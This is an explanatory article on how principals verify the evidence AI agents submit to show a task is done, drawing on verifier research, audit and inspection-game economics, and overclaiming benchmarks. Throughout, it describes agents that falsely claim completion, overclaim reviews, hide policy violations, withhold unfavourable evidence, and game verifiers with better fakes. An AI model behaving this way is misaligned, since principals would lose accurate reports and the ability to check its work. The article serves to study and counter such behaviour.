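# Verifying the evidence AI agents submit to show that a task is done

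## What does it mean to reward an agent on evidence it submits itself?

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions to reach a goal someone has set for it. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) stresses that nobody writes down the steps in advance, so the agent has to work out which searches to run or which buttons to press. The idea is older than large language models. In a 1995 definition that *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reprints, Wooldridge and Jennings described agents as operating without direct human intervention and taking the initiative.

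That independence makes it hard to confirm that a task is done, because whoever set it did not watch the work. When the agent says it has finished, it usually submits supporting evidence, such as a summary, a screenshot or a log. Somebody then has to decide whether to believe the agent, and a reward often depends on the decision.

### The five parts of the scheme

Every arrangement of this kind has a task, a completion claim, submitted evidence, a verifier and a reward. The principal, meaning the developer who trains the model or the customer who pays for the work, sets the task and gives the reward. The completion claim is the agent's statement that it has done the task, or a stated part of it. Submitted evidence is whatever the agent hands over to support that claim. The verifier is the person, program or model that accepts or rejects the claim. Researchers call a language model in this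 role an LLM judge.

*Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating verifiers, provides notation for most of this. A task has a statement T and an initial environment state E₀, which includes files and data. The agent's messages and tool calls form its trajectory τ, and executing τ on E₀ produces a final state E_f. A verifier V returns PASS or FAIL, and someone has to decide beforehand which of these things it may read. On τ²-bench, a standard test built from simulated customer-service conversations, V receives the list of messages and the database before and after the run. The notation has no separate symbol for submitted evidence. A scheme that relies on such evidence replaces some or all of V's inputs with material the agent picks, which is one of the three options that the Youtu-Agent Team compares in *SmartSnap* (2025).

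### Training rewards and payments

A training reward is a number. In reinforcement learning the developer has the model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model so that the behaviour in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely and the behaviour in low-scoring ones less likely. GRPO, the training method in *SmartSnap*, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

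A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here R_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i sets the size and direction of the update. Suppose the agent makes four attempts and the verifier accepts two (reward 1) and rejects two (reward 0). The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A_i is +1 for the accepted attempts and −1 for the rejected ones. If one of the accepted attempts only looked finished, its A_i is still +1, and the update reinforces whatever made it look finished, even if the model has no goal of earning reward.

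A payment does not change the model and goes to whoever operates the agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a market in which a smart contract, a program that releases money on coded conditions, withholds payment if verification fails. Such a program cannot judge the quality of a written analysis, for example, so the proposal adds an AI judge that receives the output and the contract's constraints and returns pass or fail. Risky tasks would also require a bond, a deposit that the agent forfeits if an overseer finds its conduct malicious or negligent. The bond would be held in escrow, which means a third party or a program locks it until a stated condition is met.

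A principal can undo a mistaken payment more easily than a mistaken training reward. A customer can ask for a refund, whereas a training update also changes how the model behaves on later tasks. But in both cases the reward depends only on the verifier's verdict, so a false claim that the verifier accepts gets the same reward as a true one.

### One task and five kinds of evidence

A customer subscribes to a video plan and a music plan from the same merchant. She tells an agent to cancel the video plan and leave the music plan alone. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, calls these two conditions target satisfaction (the intended change happened) and non-interference (the protected items did not change). It also requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, because otherwise an agent could claim credit for a cancellation the customer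 had made last month.

The table lists four things the agent could submit, from weak to strong. The last row is something the verifier fetches itself.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who could alter it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "done" | The agent | The agent | Everything but the claim |
| A screenshot | The merchant's page supplies the content; the agent picks the moment | The agent, if it handles the image file | Anything off screen, and anything that happens later |
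| The action log | The software that runs the agent | The operator, and the agent if it can write to the log | Whether the actions had a lasting effect |
| A signed message from the merchant | The merchant | Only a holder of the merchant's key, though the agent can withhold it | Whatever the message does not mention, such as the music plan |
| The merchant's account record | The merchant's system | The merchant, and anyone else with write access | How the account came to be in that condition |

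An agent's statement that it is "done" adds no evidence to its claim of completion. *SmartSnap* points out that an agent whose reward depends on its own summary has an incentive to leave out its failures. *StructAgent* (2026) treats the agent's "DONE" as a proposal to be checked. In one of its cases, the agent had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet and claimed completion when only eight were there. An auditing step rechecked the cells and kept the task open until all 21 were filled in.

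A screenshot's value as evidence depends largely on when it was taken. A screenshot of the cancellation dialog from before the click shows only what the agent was about to do. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a verifier for agents that use computers, classes such a screenshot as asserted evidence, along with the agent's closing message, while one taken after the action can count as attested evidence, an observation of the state itself. Even a later screenshot covers only one screen at one moment. It may show the video plan as "cancelled" while the music plan is out of view further down the page.

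An action log is harder for the agent to invent, since the software around it (the harness) normally writes the log. The log may contain a click on "Cancel plan" and the page that came back. The click proves that the agent tried to cancel, but not that the merchant stored the cancellation, just as a logged edit doesn't prove that the file was saved.

Logs have another weakness. When the agent designs the test, an authentic log of it can still support a false conclusion. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models running in different harnesses, examined 45 failed runs. Thirty-five ended in a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every specified requirement. No harness had shown the agent the real acceptance criterion, so each agent had to devise its own. One agent reported pixel-perfect graphics, but the grader, whose reference image was hidden from the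 agent, rejected them on that point.

A signed message is the first item on the list whose wording the agent does not control. The merchant uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the message has not been altered. However, the agent still chooses which messages to forward. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) counts transaction receipts among the evidence that is independent of a model's narrative, but warns that an agent can select evidence that makes an incorrect action look successful. For example, if the agent cancelled both plans and the merchant signed two confirmations, the agent could forward only the one for the video plan, leading the verifier to believe that only that plan was cancelled.

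The account record shows whether both conditions are met, provided the verifier reads both lines. Under similar instructions printed in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), LLM judges must treat the workspace as ground truth and give no weight to a statement like "8 tests passing" until they have checked it. Such checks work best where the agent cannot write to what the judge reads. The merchant controls its own database, but a coding agent may be able to edit the files the verifier will open.

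### Record evidence and state evidence

The difference between the log and the account also matters for tasks other than subscriptions. Record evidence comes from the log of what the agent did, and state evidence comes from directly inspecting the delivered result or the system the agent changed. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a verifier on this distinction, using the word "world" for state. The verifier assigns each condition the minimum kind of evidence that may settle it. If a condition needs state evidence, record evidence can neither satisfy nor refute it. For example, "The video plan is inactive" needs state evidence, but the log is enough for "The agent opened the billing page." If only record evidence supports the final outcome, the system does not pass it and marks it as unverified.

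The merchant's signed message is a third party's statement about the account at the time of signing, and the agent passes it to the verifier, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. Because it comes from a third party, it is better evidence than a log for most purposes, but a verifier that relies on it still hasn't checked the account.

### Wrong verdicts

The false acceptance rate, which papers call the false positive rate, is the share of undone or failed tasks that the verifier accepts as done. The false rejection rate is the share of properly completed tasks that it rejects. If an agent properly completes 60 of 100 runs of the subscription task, a verifier that accepts 10 of the 40 failed runs and rejects 6 of the 60 completed ones has a false acceptance rate of 25% and a false rejection rate of 10%. It rewards 64 runs, of which 10 (about 16%) failed. With the same verifier error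 rates, that share is larger for an agent that fails more often.

A stricter verifier will usually make fewer false acceptances and more false rejections. The verifier in *SmartSnap* must assume that anything the evidence does not show did not happen. *SCOUT* (2026), a system for computer-use safety, gives its probing agent nearly the opposite instruction: the task succeeded if the final state meets the requirement, even without proof that the agent being checked acted. These instructions conflict less than they seem to, because the *SmartSnap* verifier sees only what the agent submits, so any gap counts against the agent, while the probing agent in *SCOUT* can inspect the final state itself.

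Some verifiers may also abstain. *VeriCUA* does so in live environments when the evidence does not show whether a requirement was met, because, according to Sun and colleagues, the verifier should not attach unsupported labels to training data. A developer can drop an unresolved attempt from the training set, but when the reward is a payment, someone eventually has to keep the money.

Once an agent has found a way to produce false acceptances, they are no longer random errors. Reward hacking means obtaining the reward without doing what the principal meant to reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits aimed at a reward or measurement mechanism. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses it more loosely, as a synonym for specification gaming, and sorts cases by where the flaw lies. Sometimes the flaw is in the scoring rule. A verifier that accepts any screenshot containing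 the word "cancelled" will accept a screenshot of a note in which the agent has typed that word. In other cases the rule is sensible but the environment gives the agent too much access, such as permission to write to the folder that holds its own log. The developer must change what earns the reward in the first case and block the agent from writing to the folder in the second.

### Four failures

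A completion claim can go wrong in four ways, and the evidence that would expose the problem is different for each.

An agent may report work that never happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer her reservation has changed and a $686 refund is on its way, while the database has no record of either. Advani uses "false success" for a completion claim that the final state of the system contradicts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies overclaims, which are reports of work that the agent's own trajectory shows it did not do. A report can be one without being the other. If the agent clicks "Cancel plan", the merchant's server silently drops the request, and the agent reports the plan as cancelled, the report is a false success but not an overclaim, because the agent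 did click the button. If the agent cancels the plan correctly but says it also checked the music plan, when it never opened that page, it has overclaimed even though the account is in order.

A principal can also reward an agent for admitting that it failed. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reports that its coding agent Codex, in early testing, often falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks. During training, OpenAI then penalised results inconsistent with the agent's actions and rewarded the agent for correctly acknowledging that resources were missing. The rate at which the agent correctly stated that it could not complete the task rose from 0.15 to 0.85. OpenAI measured this on synthetic samples resembling the situations it had trained for, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

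The agent may also have done the work badly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked for a repair because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and announced that the tables would now exist. They were still missing because the routine discarded every block of database commands, since each block began with a comment. A log would have confirmed that the agent made the edits. Cancelling the music plan by mistake is the same kind of failure.

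An agent can also complete a task by forbidden means, which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. They tested three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, and found that 27–78% of the successes the benchmark reported concealed violations, such as broken policy rules or false statements to the customer. An LLM judge identified the violations, with a manual analysis of 131 cases, so any errors it made affect the exact percentages. In the subscription example, to avoid a notice period, the agent might falsely tell the merchant that the customer has died. The account record would look the same as after a proper cancellation, so state evidence wouldn't reveal the lie and the verifier would need the trajectory.

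Lastly, the agent may have completed the task correctly but be unable to prove it. For example, the merchant may send no confirmation, the agent may close the page, and the verifier may have no login to check the order. If the verifier rejects the claim, training pushes the model away from correct behaviour, or an operator goes unpaid for a job its agent completed.

### Why principals rely on submitted evidence

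Ideally, a principal would therefore inspect every result, but this is often too much work. Google, introducing its agent platform Antigravity, observes that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious, and has agents produce screenshots, browser recordings and task lists for the user to review. Yang and colleagues note that developers rarely follow each action, so the agent's report becomes the main account of the work, both for them and for any later agent that picks it up. Automating the checks also takes work or money, because somebody has to write a checking script for each kind of task or pay for a model to read whole trajectories.

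The working environment may also be gone, since agents commonly work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the operator deletes afterwards. Sun and colleagues had this problem when they tested *Agent-as-a-Verifier* on 445 recorded runs of command-line tasks. The dataset included no live environments, so they replayed each run's commands inside the task's official container image to recover the final state. That wouldn't work for the subscription, because repeating the same clicks would start from an account that the first run had already changed.

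The result may also be in someone else's system. The customer can log in and check, but that takes some of the time she meant to save. A developer or a company that sends agents to hundreds of merchants would need access to each one's records, and a merchant has no particular reason to grant it. If a merchant refuses, the verifier has only what the agent submits, and the agent's side gains from a favourable verdict.

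## When does it pay an agent to do the work rather than only claim it?

An agent whose operator gains from a favourable verdict can either do the task or skip it and submit a false claim that may pass. Which option is better for the operator depends on the resources the work requires, how often the principal checks, how well a check separates done from undone work, and how much the operator loses if the claim is rejected. Economists developed the theory of this choice for tax audits, insurance claims, speeding drivers and teachers' pay, and most of it applies to AI agents. Training can push a model towards the better-rewarded option even if the model doesn't weigh these factors itself.

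### The incentive condition

Let w be the pay for an accepted claim, c the cost of doing the work, and k the cost of making a false claim, such as the computing time to write a convincing summary. The agent or its operator posts a bond L and loses it if the verifier rejects the claim. The principal checks each claim with probability p and pays every claim it does not check. A check accepts done work with probability t and undone work with probability f, so f is the false acceptance rate and 1 − t is the false rejection rate. Assume for now that the agent or its operator cares only about average earnings.

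An agent that does the work always spends c. With probability p(1 − t) a check wrongly rejects the work, and the agent then loses both its pay and its bond. On average it earns

w − p(1 − t)(w + L) − c

An agent that makes a false claim spends only k, but a check is more likely to reject it:

w − p(1 − f)(w + L) − k

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that working pays at least as well as a false claim when

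p(t − f)(w + L) ≥ c − k

The right side is what the agent saves by not working. The left side is how much more a false claimant loses to rejections, on average, than an honest worker does. It depends on the gap between t and f, so a high t doesn't help if f is equally high. If a verifier accepts 95% of claims whether or not the work was done, the left side is zero, and no bond can make doing the work the better choice.

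Suppose an agent is paid w = 10 when its claim is accepted, doing the work costs c = 4, and making a false claim costs k = 0.5. A check accepts true claims with probability t = 0.95 and false ones with probability f = 0.25. Skipping the work saves the agent c − k = 3.5. If the principal checks every claim, doing the work raises the agent's expected payment by (t − f)w = 0.7 × 10 = 7. This is twice what is needed, so the principal doesn't need a bond. After costs, the honest agent earns 5.5 on average and the false claimant earns 2.

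If the principal checks one claim in five, the left side falls to 1.4, and cheating pays the agent 8, compared with 5.9 for doing the work. Even a perfect verifier, with t = 1 and f = 0, would raise the left side only to 2, which is still too low. The principal has to check more often (one claim in two is just enough) or raise the stake. With a bond of 15, the left side is 0.2 × 0.7 × 25 = 3.5, and the two options pay the same.

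### Tasks too hard to be worth doing

The agent also has the option of making no claim and earning nothing. This matters when the work costs more than it pays. Suppose the task would cost the agent 12 and the pay is still 10. The agent will not do the work at any level of checking, so the best the principal can hope for is that it declines. Declining is at least as good as a false claim when

p(1 − f)(w + L) ≥ w − k

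The right side rises from 3.5 for the ordinary task to 9.5 for the hard one, because an agent that cheats on the hard task gains almost the whole payment. On the ordinary task, it could have earned the payment honestly, so it gains only the effort it saves. For the hard task, the bond must now be about 2.7 if the principal checks every claim, and about 53 if it checks one in five.

As tasks get harder, cheating becomes the better option before honest work stops being profitable. If every claim is checked but agents post no bond, a false claim still earns 2 on average, because a quarter of the fakes pass and each costs only 0.5. An honest agent earns 9.5 minus the cost of the work, so cheating earns more once that cost exceeds 7.5, although honest work would still make a profit until the cost reached 9.5.

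The principal often doesn't know how hard a task is for a particular agent. If it checks one claim in five and asks for the bond of 15 that suits an ordinary task, a false claim on the hard task earns 5.75 on average. An agent facing a mixture of tasks would do the easy ones and fake the hard ones. The early Codex's false claims on hard tasks fit this pattern, but they don't show that the same incentive caused them. The principal can ask for a smaller bond if it pays the agent something for admitting failure.

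### Why check only some claims?

Checking everything would make large bonds unnecessary, but checks cost money. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) asked what contract two parties should make when one can see the other's income only by paying for an audit. His model covers both a firm that owes money to an investor and a policyholder who claims for a loss. Before anyone knows the income, the parties agree which reports of it will lead to an audit and how much money will change hands.

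Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on something only the firm knows, since the firm would always report whatever minimized its payment. So the firm pays a fixed sum whenever there is no audit. If it says it can't afford that sum, the investor audits it and takes less. Townsend shows that under his assumptions, the best contract has the investor audit only when income is low. Ordinary debt works this way, since the borrower either pays the agreed amount or defaults and opens its books.

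Only reports that earn money for whoever makes them are worth auditing. For an AI agent, that means the claim that the task is done. An admission of failure that earns nothing needs no audit, because nobody gains by faking it. If the principal starts to pay for admissions, it has to check some of those too.

Townsend then let the parties audit at random. In his example, income is either high or low, and only a report of low income can trigger an audit. If an audit is certain, a firm that hides a high income ends up with nothing, which is strictly worse than honesty. The investor can therefore audit slightly less often without making the lie worthwhile, and each skipped audit saves resources. Similarly, in the ordinary task above, checking every claim gives 7 when only 3.5 is required, so the principal can halve its checks. Townsend regarded the advantage of random audits as a major criticism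 of his own fixed rule, and noted that bank examiners and tax authorities already audit partly at random.

His checks make no errors, and both sides trust a random device to decide when the checks happen. He also found that the audit rate could approach zero only if there were no limit on how severe the punishment for a lie could be.

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) made a more general case for rare checks and heavy penalties. In his model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. For someone indifferent to risk, the deterrent is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. The state can therefore halve the probability, double the punishment and deter just as many people, while spending less on police and courts. By this logic, the cheapest policy combines a probability close to zero with an enormous penalty.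 Fines suit this policy better than prison because, apart from collection costs, they only transfer money, as does a forfeited bond.

The agent faces the same trade-off. In the running example, p(w + L) must be at least 5 to make work the better choice on the ordinary task, and at least about 12.7 to deter a false claim on the hard task.

| Share of claims checked | Bond needed, ordinary task | Bond needed, task too hard to do | Chance that an honest worker loses its bond |
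|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 2.7 | 5% |
| 1 in 2 | None | 15.3 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 5 | 15 | 53.3 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 40 | 117 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 490 | 1,257 | 0.05% |

Becker recommended the bottom row only with reservations. He noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his theory, this means offenders like risk, and the cheapest policy then keeps the probability of conviction well above zero. He also suggested that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. A human verifier could likewise hesitate to reject a job worth 10 on learning that rejection would cost the operator 1,257. If the verifier accepted doubtful claims as a result, f would rise and the bond would have to grow again.

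### When the principal decides whether to check

So far p has been fixed, but a principal that pays for each check will want to stop checking once it believes agents are honest. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, makes this objection to Becker and to the deterrence theory that followed him. Tsebelis calls their mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it treats a rational opponent like the weather, which doesn't change when people carry umbrellas. Police, however, adjust their patrols to how many people speed.

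In Tsebelis's game, drivers speed if the police are absent and obey if they are present, while the police prefer to patrol only if drivers are speeding. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium both sides choose at random between their options. Drivers speed just often enough to leave the police indifferent about patrolling, and that frequency depends only on the police's payoffs. A higher fine therefore reduces patrolling but leaves speeding unchanged. Tsebelis argues that the players need not be very rational to reach this equilibrium, because they can get there by switching to whichever choice has been working better.

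In the running example too, a bond reduces checking without making the agents more honest. Suppose that each check costs the principal 2, that a rejection saves it the pay of 10, and that any forfeited bond goes to a third party. Before the cost of the check, checking a false claim saves 7.5 on average, and checking an honest one saves 0.5 through wrongful rejections. The principal is therefore indifferent about checking when about 21% of claims are false. A bond of 15 reduces the share of claims it checks from half to a fifth, but about 21% of all claims are still false.

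Inspection games, the branch of game theory that studies such problems, grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection Games*, 1995). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyzes a simple case, ticket checks on Munich's public transport. It finds that in equilibrium the share of passengers inspectors check equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.50 per check, inspectors would check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of passengers would travel without paying.

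A higher fine reduces cheating in this game, unlike in Tsebelis's, because the transport company keeps the fines and so has more reason to go on checking when they are larger. If the principal in the running example keeps the forfeited bond of 15, the equilibrium share of false claims drops from 21% to about 4%.

However, if the principal keeps the bond of 53, it would profit from checking agents that never cheat, because a check on honest work costs 2 and brings in about 3.2 on average through wrongful rejections. It would profit more from a verifier that rejects too much. Sending the bond to a third party removes that incentive but brings back the 21%.

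A principal can avoid much of this problem by committing to a checking rate in advance. Avenhaus models arms-control inspections that sometimes raise false alarms, which hurt both sides. If the inspector decides on the day whether to inspect, it would prefer not to inspect a state that obeys the treaty, so full compliance is not an equilibrium. An inspector that can credibly announce its policy beforehand can choose one that makes compliance the state's best reply.

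Research on contracts without such commitment supports this. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* finds that a policyholder's best strategy is then to lie some of the time about the size of a loss, and *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit* finds the same for an entrepreneur reporting a project's return. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, shows that when the principal designs the whole contract to account for its inability to commit, it audits more often than it would if it could commit. Without commitment, the principal therefore does extra audits and still receives some false reports.

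Developers can commit to checking more easily than customers can. A developer can write a random check into its training code and leave it running, whereas a customer decides each time whether to spend an evening looking through an agent's work. A third party can also provide the commitment. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as it would with full commitment by handing tax audits to a manager whose incentives depend on publicly observable totals. In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017), the agent reports to a mediator, who picks a contract at random, and the principal sees the contract but not the report.

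An outside checker helps only if the agent cannot win it over. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even when the penalties for fraud are very heavy. In the incentive condition, such an auditor accepts undone work about as readily as finished work, so t − f is close to zero.

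The checks must also be hard to predict. Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although in equilibrium the fines would have covered the cost exactly. One reason, according to Avenhaus, was that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before a check could begin. If a principal checks one claim in five but always chooses coding tasks, an agent that notices the pattern can make false claims about other tasks without risking a check.

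Random checks can still be more frequent for some tasks than for others. Avenhaus reports that inspectors who divide what they inspect into groups should concentrate on the groups where violations are most profitable, and that most violations will still occur there. For AI agents, those groups are the hard tasks. A principal who knows roughly how hard each task is can check the hard ones more often and ask for a smaller bond.

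### Work that the check does not measure

The incentive condition treats a task as either done or undone, but an agent can also do only the part that the verifier will check. Suppose that proper work on the video and music subscriptions costs 4, while cancelling both plans with a single button costs 3. If the verifier reads only the line for the video plan, it accepts the proper work and the shortcut at the same rate, so the careful agent spends 1 more for nothing. A larger bond or more frequent checks make no difference, because t − f is zero for this shortcut.

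Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyse this problem for human workers. Their best-known example is paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

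In their model, a worker divides one pool of attention among activities, and giving more to one makes it harder to attend to another. They apply it to a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and a job done without any care is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality draws all the contractor's attention to punctuality. The best contract of the kind they consider therefore pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

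This conclusion assumes that the contractor will willingly do some work without a bonus. Whether a deployed AI agent does so depends on how its developer trained it. A fixed reward does not work during training, because every attempt then scores the group's average and the GRPO update has nothing to reinforce. A developer that cannot measure an essential part of a task has to find a better measure or leave that task out of training.

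Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two other remedies that don't require measuring everything. The first is to restrict what workers may do besides the main job, which matters most when that job is hard to measure. A principal could likewise deny the agent access to the button that cancels both plans. The second is to give one worker the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another the hard-to-measure tasks with weak incentives. For AI agents, this might mean paying one by results for data entry and another a flat fee for the written analysis.

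They also consider workers who put effort into manipulating the measure. The principal must then weigh the effort wasted on manipulation against the real work that the incentive brings. When the measure is submitted evidence, manipulating it means making a better fake. Suppose an agent can spend 2 instead of 0.5 on a false claim to raise its chance of passing a check from 25% to 60%. With one claim in five checked and a bond of 15, the better fake earns 6 on average, against 5.75 for honest work. The principal would need a bond of about 18.6 to make honest work the better choice again. A bond based on a verifier's performance against crude fakes will therefore be too small once agents start making good ones.

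### Who can post a bond, and who loses it

An AI agent normally owns nothing, so its operator has to post the bond, and an operator cannot lose more than it has. If the operator can't post a bond, the principal can still keep the agent honest on the ordinary task by checking half of its claims. On the hard task, even checking every claim is not enough unless the false acceptance rate falls from 25% to 5%. The principal could build up a bond by withholding pay from earlier jobs, and six payments of 10 would cover the bond of 53. But a new operator has no earlier pay to withhold, and an established one has to trust the principal to release the money.

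In training, the penalty L is a negative score that the developer can make as large as it likes. With GRPO, a larger penalty may have no effect. If every attempt in a group scores either 10 or −L, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of L, so a penalty of 1 produces the same update as a penalty of 1,000. The size matters only when some attempts receive a third score, such as zero for declining.

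Penalties also fall on agents that did the work. With the bond set just high enough to deter false claims on hard tasks, an honest worker on the ordinary task loses an average of about 0.63 per job to wrongful rejections. This average is the same whether the principal checks every claim or one in a hundred, because a larger bond offsets the rarer checks, but each loss is larger when checks are rarer. When the principal checks one claim in five, a wrongly rejected worker loses about 57, including the cost of its work, or the profit from nearly ten accepted jobs. When the principal checks one in a hundred, the worker loses the profit from about 210 jobs. A large operator can spread such losses over thousands of tasks, while a small one might go out of business after its first wrongful rejection.

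A verifier that rejects too much good work drives honest workers away. If it wrongly rejected more than about 47% of properly done work, the bond that deters false claims on hard tasks would make the ordinary task unprofitable too. Before raising the bond, a principal should measure how often its verifier rejects ordinary work that was done properly. An appeal that overturns wrongful rejections lowers this rate, but it is another check that somebody has to pay for.

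Operators that want more work can lose more than the bond. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argues against Tsebelis that the game between police and public should be modeled as repeated. When dealings repeat, a principal can refuse further work to an agent it has caught making a false claim, and the lost business adds to L. The principal can also earn a reputation for checking.

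This extra penalty nearly disappears if the operator can cheaply come back under a new name. Suppose an agent's account will bring in 40 of future profit, but a replacement with the same prospects costs 1 to set up. Closing the account then costs the operator only 1, so the principal should count only 1 towards L. An operator with many accounts could also make false claims from new ones and keep its established account clean. A bond posted before the work starts avoids this problem, because the operator loses the money whatever name it uses. But the bond has to cover each open claim separately. If one bond of 53 backs a hundred claims at once, it provides only about 0.5 per claim, and after the first rejection the other 99 have no bond behind them.

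## How often do agents report work they did not do?

In the running example, a principal gains by checking when more than about 21% of claims are false. Researchers have found that real agents make false claims at rates ranging from 3% to more than 80%. The studies differ in what they compare an agent's report with, which runs they count and how difficult their tasks are, so a principal needs those details to make much use of any of the figures.

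### What counts as a false report

Most studies check the agent's report against its trajectory, the final state, or what the records support. Checking it against the trajectory reveals overclaims, and checking it against the final state reveals false successes.

Comparing agents' reports with the records also finds claims that go further than the evidence. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a rebuilt plugin with a simulated client and then assured the user that it would start without hanging. This was not an overclaim, because the agent had run the test and it had passed. But the test had not used the real services, and the plugin hung when the user tried it.

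Researchers can also count the reports that users object to. That requires no access to the finished work, but it leaves out every false report that nobody noticed.

### Reviews that agents could have finished

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduces OverclaimBench, the largest test of overclaiming. In each of its five tasks, an agent must review a collection of files. In the two document tasks, the agent turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief and vets a set of mathematical proofs. In the three code tasks, it audits the security of a billing service, reviews an infrastructure configuration, and decides whether a payments service is ready to ship.

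All five tasks were feasible. The researchers broke no tools and withheld no files, and every collection fit within every model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the prompts, the researchers put no pressure on the agents to hide anything and asked each one to report how it had scoped its review.

Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line programs, such as Claude Code and Codex. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

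A file counted as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appears nowhere else in the collection, even if the line was only in a search result. Seeing just the file's name did not count. Lines read by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent can start, also counted. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified what the agents had said about those incomplete reviews. It received each agent's final reply, any saved report, and lists of the files the agent had and had not touched. It recorded an explicit overclaim only if the agent said it had read files in full, had left at least one of them untouched, and gave no qualification that excused the gap.

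| Outcome of the run | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and the agent did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, and the agent claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* reports that agents made an explicit false claim about 52.8% of 774 incomplete reviews and did not mention that the review was incomplete for another 27.5%. The paper counts both as misleading, which gives its headline figure of 80.4%.

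The ranking of models depends on whether silence about unfinished work counts as misreporting. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest share of the twelve models, but it said nothing about the gap in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 was never silent and made a false claim in 59.0%. When false claims and silence are combined, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate and GPT-5.6-luna the highest, at 96.2%. Counting silence seems fair here because the prompt asked about scope.

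The last column of the table is based on defects that the researchers planted in the files, one to four per task. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, mostly because of the lines they had not read. The false claim makes these misses worse because it leaves the reader with no reason to look again. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but they had warned the reader. Their higher miss rate partly reflects the proof task, where admissions were more common and the defects were harder to spot.

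The benchmark misses some exaggeration because an agent that read one line of each file and claimed a thorough review would not count as overclaiming. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

### Does handing out the work help?

Splitting a review among subagents should make it easier to finish. To test this, the researchers ran three Claude and three GPT models another 1,200 times on the same tasks. They required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review in half the runs and forbade it in the other half.

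In both model families, requiring delegation increased the share of runs that touched every file, although the increase was not clear for GPT-5.6-terra. It did not make the agents more open about incomplete reviews. Of the incomplete reviews, 50.3% came with an explicit false claim. Including those where the agent stayed silent about the gaps, between 83% and 100% were misleading, depending on the model. Delegation raised the misleading share for the Claude models, while the share for the GPT models was at or near 100% with or without it.

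One possible reason is that the main agent repeats claims from its subagents, or helper agents, without verifying them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report on testing and risks published with the model), which acknowledges that the model can do this.

Other system cards from 2026 also cover false reports. Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Developers can use data that outsiders lack for these tests, but they also choose the tasks and the scoring. A better score on a newer card shows progress only if the tasks and scoring have stayed the same.

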